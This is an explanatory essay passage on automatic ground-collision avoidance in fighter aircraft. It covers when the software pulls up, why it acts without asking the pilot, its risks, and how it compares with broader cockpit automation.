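An F-16 diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. If it needs one second to roll upright, the roll uses 125 metres and the pull-up about 210, which comes to 385 metres with a margin of 50. At 1,000 metres, eight seconds from the ground, the software does nothing, because the pilot may be diving on purpose. At 385 metres, about three seconds from the ground, it pulls up. If the aircraft were upside down and needed two seconds to roll, the software would act at 510 metres. The speeds, roll times and margin in this example are invented.

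The designers wanted the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent a collision. They therefore made it wait to act until almost any pilot who was awake and aware of the danger would already have pulled up. Markers on the display move toward each other as the automatic manoeuvre approaches, and the pilot can override it.

### Why such a narrow rule works

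Ground-collision avoidance checks only whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, so it works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at the wrong screen. The equipment in EASA's study has to assess the pilot's condition, which is much harder than predicting a flight path.

Unlike the Army's helicopter associate, the software also doesn't have to infer much about the pilot's intentions. It can assume on every flight that the pilot wants to avoid hitting the terrain, because almost all pilots do.

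The software acts without consent because waiting for it would defeat the purpose, and the pilot has already had every chance to act. It does nothing for nearly the whole flight, so the pilot keeps flying and the out-of-the-loop problem seen in the takeover experiments hardly arises. It hands back an aircraft that is upright and climbing, which is a simple situation for a dazed pilot to understand.

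It is reasonable for ground-collision software to pull up without asking the pilot, because an unnecessary pull-up usually loses a few seconds and some height, while a missed one kills the pilot. Firing a missile at another aircraft without asking is much harder to justify. The software also has separate evidence from a map and a measured position when the pilot's senses are wrong, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had no such separate source.

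The rule has risks. An unexpected automatic manoeuvre can startle a pilot and interrupt another task. Rutten and colleagues raise this concern about airliners that avoid other aircraft automatically. A pull-up can also expose an aircraft hiding behind a ridge to enemy radar. The map may lack a new mast, and the software cannot help if damage has disabled the flight controls.

This is good evidence for the speed argument in one respect, because when the ground is three seconds away, software can act faster than a second crew member could speak. But the system also works in two-seat aircraft, and it does only one small part of a second person's job. Automatic flare dispensers already take a similar approach. The approach might also suit descents after the cabin loses pressure, which EASA's study assumes future airliners will perform automatically.

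After ground-collision avoidance pulls the aircraft up, a badly wounded pilot still needs help to navigate, manage the fuel, avoid the enemy and land. Software that did all of this would have to determine whether the pilot could continue, a problem that ground-collision avoidance does not have to solve. The pilot could instead hand over control with a switch while still conscious, but may not have the chance after being hit.
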